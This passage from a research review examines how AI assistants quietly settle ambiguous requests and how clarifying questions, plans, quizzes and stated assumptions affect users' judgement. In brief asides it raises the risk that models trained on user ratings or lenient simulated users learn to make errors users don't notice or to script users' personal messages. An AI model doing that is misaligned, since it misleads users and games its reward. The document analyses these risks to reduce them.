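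Neither safeguard would help much when a model doesn't state how it read a request. An answer to the wrong question can be consistent and cite only accurate sources, as Wen and colleagues found with research agents. Expressions of uncertainty have the same problem. Kim and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on a model appropriately and others did not. But when a model correctly calculates the wrong measure, a useful warning would have to express doubt about what the user meant rather than about the calculation.

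Some professionals know that a polished result can mislead and that they should check it, but they find checking difficult. In interviews for *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), seven participants reported that AI-made visualisations look convincing but are hard to verify.

### Judging with too little to go on

The argument assumes that users accept what the assistant gives them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on chatbots and medical decisions, found that people often rejected the chatbots' suggestions, including correct ones. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read descriptions of a medical problem. They had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers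 randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

The models alone, given the full description, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They did so in only 66–73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups did not differ significantly in their choice of what to do.

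About half of the correct suggestions were therefore lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%. Participants used judgement, but they had little basis for deciding which suggestion fitted.

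Doctors ask questions that help patients work out which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one. A patient who types a few symptoms into a chatbot has to decide alone which details to include.

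Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, and newer ones may draw out more of the symptoms. Participants also worked from a written case, whereas real patients can feel their own symptoms. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the chatbots did better, and these results were only weakly related to the results with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about the many studies of clarifying questions that rely on simulated users.

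### Messages that people send as their own

The clearest evidence that people accept an assistant's interpretation unchanged comes from personal decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could disempower someone, which it defines as leaving them with false beliefs about reality, value judgements that weren't really their own, or actions that didn't fit their values.

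Among conversations where the risk lay in people's actions, the most common pattern was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote, for example, a message to a partner or relative and the user replied "perfect" or "I'll send this". In one group of about 50 cases, users reported sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

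These users acted on someone else's reading of their relationship and later disowned it, which is close to what the argument predicts. But they had usually asked "what should I say?", so they knew they were handing over a decision. A person who receives an analysis based on an unstated choice doesn't know there was anything to decide.

Such cases were rare. Severe risk to users' beliefs about reality was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 5,600 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their values. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant. Moderate or severe risk was concentrated in certain subjects, appearing in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software.

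The low rate for software doesn't show that unstated choices are rare in software work, because Sharma and colleagues were looking for decisions that involve personal values, and their first filter removed purely technical conversations. A conversation that produced a chart counting the wrong thing would probably never have reached the main classifier.

Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This may mean that people's immediate reactions are a poor guide to their longer-term interests, or that many people want to defer to the model. In either case, training a model on these ratings could make it more likely to supply complete scripts.

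### Is the skill of framing declining?

The evidence is weakest of all for the common worry that people who receive finished answers will forget how to ask good questions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. The workers reported thinking critically in 59% of them.

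The more confident workers were that the AI could do a task, the less often they reported thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69, and e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). For example, a 60% chance (odds of 1.5) would become about 43% (odds of 0.75) with one more point of confidence in the AI. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

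The survey can't show that confidence causes people to think less. Workers may trust AI most on routine tasks, which need less thought anyway. They also reported on their own thinking, which is hard to observe.

When workers described how they thought critically, 125 mentioned checking the output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 mentioned comparing it with outside sources. Only six mentioned working out their goal beforehand. These counts don't establish that checking has replaced setting goals, because the survey may have prompted workers to mention checking. The researchers had explained critical thinking with examples that included checking an email's tone, verifying code and looking for bias in data, all of which happen after the AI has answered. People may also set goals without thinking of it as part of using AI.

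Lee and colleagues warn that people who rarely practise their judgement may lose it. They base this on older research into automation, especially Bainbridge's argument that machines take over the routine work that keeps people ready for exceptions. They surveyed workers only once, so they couldn't measure a decline. By contrast, 13 workers mentioned thinking critically to improve their own skills. One studied ChatGPT's corrections to an email and found that later emails needed fewer corrections.

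New working habits could make people worse at framing even if they remain able to do it. *Vibe Analysis* (2026), a study of people who make data visualisations, describes earlier research by Qian and colleagues at a large technology company. Analysts there used to prepare the data before looking for insights, but language models let them start with the insights. Qian and colleagues cautioned that some of the changes they saw could lead to shallower understanding. This is plausible, because someone who cleans a sales file by hand will see that it has separate columns for units and revenue.

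### What users can still do with a finished result

Users can question a result after they receive it, and many do. In Anthropic's sample, 85.7% of conversations involved building on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one, although choosing conversations with several exchanges must have raised that figure. A finished result can also help people work out what they want. A teacher in Lee and colleagues' survey of workers asked for an image for a presentation on hand washing and noticed that it had no soap dispensers. The teacher then thought about "what the image really needed to show" and got a much better one. The first image helped the teacher frame the request better, but the missing dispensers were easy to see.

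People also have good reasons to leave the framing to an assistant. In the same survey, 55 workers said a task was too trivial to need critical thought, and 11 said checking was someone else's job. Sharma and colleagues argue that neither deferring to an assistant nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. They compare the loss of skill to losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They care about whether people end up with accurate beliefs and act in line with their values.

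By that standard, a user who doesn't care how a program sorts their holiday photos loses nothing by letting the assistant decide. The defence is weaker when the user would have cared. A director can delegate the choice of measure by telling an analyst to "use whichever measure you think best", and can ask about it later. But if the director doesn't realise that there is more than one measure, they haven't delegated the choice and won't think to ask about it.

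## What keeps the user's judgement in the exchange?

Clarifying questions help an assistant find out what a user wants, but they don't necessarily help the user judge the result, and they may make the user less careful with it. To remedy acting by default, researchers have mostly trained models to learn more about the user's wishes. Other remedies tell the user more about the model's choices. These are often easier to try, but there is less evidence that they work.

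### Better understood, and less careful

An experiment in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the difference matters. In it, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a car, with help from an assistant. Half received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers.

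Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement that stayed on screen beside the chat. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of these requirements. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation matched that preference but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

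| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

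All of these differences were statistically significant. The questions did some good, because participants who answered them asked for fewer changes based on personal preference (11% of cases against 19%). These participants accepted more of both the correct and the faulty recommendations, but they didn't clearly become worse at telling the two apart. The gap between the acceptance rates was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. They also noticed and reported somewhat fewer violations, but those differences could be due to chance.

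Participants who had answered questions accepted more faults, mostly in the parts the questions had covered. They kept the faulty paragraph 72% of the time when it dealt with one of those parts and 59% of the time when it didn't, compared with 57% when there were no questions. Participants also pointed out the violation less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% against 37%).

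Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, as it would in a conversation between people. Or the paragraph may look right because it follows the user's own choice. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always used the answers it received. After answering "revenue" to "units or revenue?", the manager who asked about northern sales might, for either reason, not think to check whether the file fully covers both quarters.

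An assistant should still ask questions, since a good one can prevent more faults than it leads users to accept. Suppose an assistant gives 200 faulty answers and users accept 39% of them, or 78. If asking questions raises acceptance to 52%, the assistant has to cut its faulty answers by a quarter, to 150, to keep accepted faults at 78. A question that settles the main ambiguity in a request could easily reduce faulty answers by more than that.

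Zheng and colleagues used prepared recommendations, and participants had nothing personal at stake. Two-thirds of the recommendations contained a violation, probably far more than people meet in ordinary use. The violations were relatively easy to check. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement but only one caught a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main study. An unstated choice between units and revenue could be even harder to catch, because the manager has no written requirement to compare it with.

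### Rewarding the whole conversation

Double-turn preference labels look one exchange ahead before judging a clarifying question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. For each candidate reply, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue, score each one, and take the average:

reward for a reply = average of (task success + engagement − length penalty)

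Task success is scored by comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. A language model scores engagement. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and is given the goal. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

Leaving engagement aside, suppose such a reward gives 1 for success, and subtracts 0.2 for each chart the manager has to read and 0.05 for a short question. Nine in ten managers who ask this question mean units. If the assistant asks first, every manager gets the right chart, for a reward of 0.75. If it guesses units, nine managers get the right chart immediately, for 0.8 each, and the tenth corrects it and reads a second chart, for 0.6. The average is 0.78, so guessing gets a higher reward than asking.

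But that assumes the tenth manager notices the mistake. If the manager accepts the wrong chart, the conversation fails and scores −0.2. Guessing then averages 0.70, and asking scores higher. A simulated user that knows the goal and always corrects mistakes makes guessing look safer than it is. Training with such a user can teach a model to rely on corrections that real people won't make.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each participant worked with the original model, the original model with instructions to be proactive, or the trained model. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original model, and 15.6% less than those using the original model with instructions.

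The study's best-known result, a 17.6% gain in satisfaction, matches the difference in the share of people who gave their document one of the highest ratings, 56.9% against 39.3%. The difference in average ratings was much smaller. Microsoft's *CollabLLM*, a summary of the project its researchers worked on, gives gains over the better of the two other assistants of 0.12 for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, each rated from 1 to 10.

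One participant liked the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". This suggests that a good question can help users define the task as well as help the model understand it. But another participant complained about having to repeat information. On a separate test, the trained model asked about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model. It also asked more needless questions, answering 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

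Wu and colleagues had people rate their own documents and the experience of writing them, but didn't test whether users caught the assistant's mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people were more satisfied and also accepted more faults, so a higher rating alone can't show that users kept their judgement.

### When the simulated user is too easy

Real users are also harder to please than simulated ones. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different simulated users. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to act as a user. The assistant trained with this simulator raised its score in their conversations from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 during training. But people preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which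 is no better than chance.

The researchers made a more realistic simulated user by training a model on what people had typed in WildChat. They then had 283 people each compare two assistants over at least five turns of a writing task. People preferred the assistant trained with the simulated user to the untrained version 58.1% of the time.

These results seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' study, where a model acting as the user was enough to produce gains with real people. The two studies used different models and rewards, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

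A more realistic simulated user might also copy people's failure to notice mistakes. That could help training, provided that something other than the user's reaction determines the reward. Otherwise, the model could learn to make mistakes that users don't notice. The judges in Suh and colleagues' study could see what the user wanted, so they could mark down a wrong answer even if the simulated user accepted it.

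*CollabBench* (2026) gives a small example of how ratings can depend on a model's manner. Fifteen people worked with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both versions trained to collaborate finished in fewer steps than the original, but participants had less trust in the one trained without a reward for emotional tone because it seemed efficient but cold. *CollabSciReM* (2026) adds scientific rigour to the reward for research conversations. Domain experts found its answers more novel and less often hallucinated. Their ratings are useful evidence about the answers, but they don't show whether scientists using the model would be better at judging them.

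### Predicting the user's objection

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train a model to anticipate the user's reply. The model writes a hidden draft, predicts the user's response, and revises up to three times if it predicts a complaint. It can also ask a question or submit its last draft. During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones, so the model can learn from its wrong predictions.

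The method reached 79.6% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also did slightly better on writing and coding, though the coding gain could be due to chance. Training the model to predict replies, with the same reward, reduced the number of messages the simulated user had to write by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks.

Questions made up 32.7% of the trained model's actions in writing tasks, where requests left more unspecified. The model rarely asked questions in coding and never in mathematics. When Zeng and colleagues added a training bonus for varying its actions, it asked more questions but did worse on all three kinds of task. The bonus rewarded variety rather than useful questions, so this result shows only that asking more often isn't enough to improve performance.

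Such a model might draft a chart of units for the manager, predict the reply "I meant revenue", and switch to revenue before showing anything. If the prediction is right, the manager doesn't have to correct the chart. If it is wrong, the manager sees a chart revised in response to an objection they wouldn't have made. Either way, the manager doesn't learn that there was a choice between units and revenue. Zeng and colleagues also warn that revising on a prediction can make the model overconfident when only the user has the missing information, and say that it should ask instead. They haven't yet tested the method with people.

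### Learning what a user usually means

An assistant could also ask less by remembering how earlier misunderstandings were resolved. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, called CAPA, in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*. In one example, a programmer asks to "normalise" some data. This could mean rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, which turns 10, 20 and 30 into 0, 0.5 and 1. It could also mean measuring each value's distance from the average in standard deviations, which gives −1, 0 and 1 (using the sample standard deviation). Both are correct, but a colleague would know which one this programmer usually means.

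Xu and colleagues gave 12 models five earlier coding sessions with a simulated user, then a new ambiguous request from the same user. On average, the history raised the share of tasks that models solved in their first reply by 15.6 percentage points, but the share they eventually solved by only 6.8 points, so it mainly saved turns. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, solving 60.3% of tasks in its first reply with the history and 24.3% without it.

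Much of the gain didn't depend on knowing the particular user. Xu and colleagues also gave three models the same number of sessions from other users:

| Solved in the first reply | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

For GPT-5.5, other users' sessions produced nearly all of the improvement. They may have shown the model how such tasks usually turn out, or made it more likely to write code instead of asking first. GLM-5.2 gained another 12 points when it had the right user's history, which is better evidence that it learned the user's habits.

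The simulated users were consistent by design, but real people change jobs, projects and goals. A manager who has asked about revenue all year may want units when planning factory shifts. An assistant that silently follows the habit will be wrong, and the manager may be especially slow to notice because it has always been right. The assistant could still follow the habit but add a short note, such as "I've used revenue, as in your earlier reports", so that the manager can object.

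*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains models to write reflections after each session and use them in later ones. It reports supporting results from a study with real users. These reflections could also help users if users could read and correct them. Xu and colleagues measured whether the code worked and the number of turns, but not whether users understood the choices behind the code.

### Reviewing a plan before the work begins

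A plan gives the user something to judge before the agent has done much work, but it helps only if the user can spot its flaws. Claude Code, for instance, can present a plan for approval before it edits any files.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The agent carried out six simulated everyday tasks, including credit card payments and travel planning. Some participants could edit its plan, some could step in while it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the right result.

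Letting people edit the plans didn't improve their judgement. In all four groups, people's trust matched the plan's quality only about half the time. They usually trusted the plans whether or not they were sound, so their judgements were right 75–97% of the time for the three sound plans and only 3–27% for the three flawed ones. Editing made the sound plans slightly worse on average. People who could edit also reported more mental effort and frustration.

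Editing did help with one badly flawed plan, which put two actions into a single step, and the agent then missed one of the transactions. Nobody who had to use the original plan completed this task correctly, compared with 10–13% of those who could edit it. In another task, the plan was sound but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary, a mistake that approving the plan at the start would not have caught. Participants who could step in while the agent worked succeeded about 22% of the time, and the others about 5%.

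Participants in this study followed instructions that the researchers had written. People working on their own projects know more about what they want, which may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans. So although the study gives reason to doubt that people will spot a flawed plan, it doesn't show how well they recognise a misreading of their own request.

### Interviews, logs and quizzes

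In Anthropic's July 2026 field guide to Claude Fable 5, Thariq Shihipar, a member of the company's technical staff, recommends several ways to stay involved in an agent's work. This is a practitioner's advice, and the article reports no test of whether the methods help. They would also miss some misreadings unless the user adapted them:

| Practice | What the agent does | What could go wrong in the sales example |
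|---|---|---|
| Interview | Asks one question at a time, favouring those whose answers would most affect the design | The agent doesn't realise that "sales" is ambiguous, so it never asks |
| Plan | Puts the decisions the user is most likely to change at the top | The plan says "compare sales by quarter" without naming the measure |
| Log of deviations | Takes the cautious option when it has to depart from the plan, and records it | Counting units doesn't depart from that plan, so the log is empty |
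| Quiz | Explains the finished work, then tests the user on it | The quiz marks "northern sales fell 10%" as the right answer |

The practices cover different stages, so they could make up for each other's weaknesses. If an interview makes users less careful, as Zheng and colleagues' results suggest it might, a quiz afterwards could make them look again. Shihipar accepts a code change only after answering every quiz question correctly, because just reading the change gives a poor sense of what it does.

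The agent that did the work also writes the quiz, so a user can get full marks by learning the agent's interpretation. A better quiz would include questions about the agent's choices, such as "What would the headline have been if the chart had shown revenue?" A manager who couldn't answer would at least discover that another measure was available.

Before unfamiliar work, Shihipar also asks for a "blind spot pass," in which Claude explains what the user may not know to ask about. When he can't describe the look he wants, he asks for four very different designs. The designs work well as choices because he can see how they differ. Two charts of northern sales, one rising and one falling, would have the same advantage.

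### Stating assumptions so that users can judge them

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) tested what happens when people can edit an assistant's assumptions. Eighteen experienced data analysts used three systems built on GPT-4 Turbo. One listed its assumptions and immediately ran the analysis. The other two let analysts change the assumptions before the code ran, one for the whole task and the other one step at a time.

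The researchers chose tasks that the assistant always got wrong without help. One task was to find the five most highly rated Nivea products, and the assistant missed that the brand's products appeared under several sub-brands. Analysts had to find and fix such problems, and the researchers gave hints to any who declared a task finished too early.

Analysts felt more in control when they could edit the assumptions, and said checking was easier. One explained that with fixed assumptions they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But the evidence that they checked better is weak. They needed 13 hints with fixed assumptions, 10 when they could edit the whole plan, and 8 when they worked step by step. With so few people, these differences could easily be due to chance.

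All three systems stated their assumptions, so the experiment can't show whether stating them is better than hiding them. It does show that users may not question a stated assumption, even when they are experts who know that finding mistakes is part of the job.

One likely reason is that an assumption such as "sales are measured by the units column" doesn't tell the reader what difference the choice makes. Listing alternative methods didn't reliably help Virk and Liu's marketers either. A more useful report would name the readings the assistant considered, say which one it chose, and give the result under the others. Here is the sales answer in that form:

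> I took "sales" to mean revenue, which rose 8% in the north, from £10,000 to £10,800. If you meant units, sales fell 10%, from 1,000 to 900. Revenue still rose because the price went up from £10 to £12. You may have meant profit, but the file has no cost figures. It also doesn't show why units fell. I haven't suggested any action because whether this is a problem depends on which measure you're responsible for.

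The manager can correct the measure without reading any code or knowing which columns the file contains. The answer also leaves the manager to decide whether the fall in units is bad news and whether to look for an explanation. It is much shorter than a chart with a five-step recovery plan, although a manager who asked for units would still not need all of it.

Longer tasks involve too many choices to report in this much detail. An agent could decide which ones to mention by changing them one at a time and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the delivery example, leaving out the ten late orders changed the average wait from 6.6 days to four, so the agent should tell the manager. If rounding the dates changed the average by only an hour, the agent could put that in an appendix or not mention it.

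With 20 choices and two options for each, changing one choice at a time takes 20 extra runs. The agent might then miss choices that matter only in combination, but testing every combination would take over a million runs (2²⁰). It would also miss any alternative it never thought of. A list of the readings considered can make a report look more complete than it is, so users may still need to ask what isn't on the list.

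### Questions that make the user think

An assistant can also ask a question to help the user reason about an answer, rather than to learn what they want. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which such questions helped people recognise flawed claims. They also cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who made people think more deliberately about an AI's advice. People then relied on bad advice less often but rated the system less favourably.

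A manager can answer "Shall I send this to the board?" without deciding what the figures mean, but has to decide that to answer "Would you still call this a bad quarter, given that revenue rose?" The second kind of question takes more effort to answer, so the assistant should probably save it for results that depend on a doubtful choice.

Zheng and colleagues suggest asking users to compare a finished recommendation with their requirements, particularly after clarifying questions have made it feel settled. They also suggest that the assistant check the parts that feel settled more thoroughly. Neither idea was part of their experiment. If people rate an assistant lower for making them think, a model trained on those ratings will probably learn to stop.
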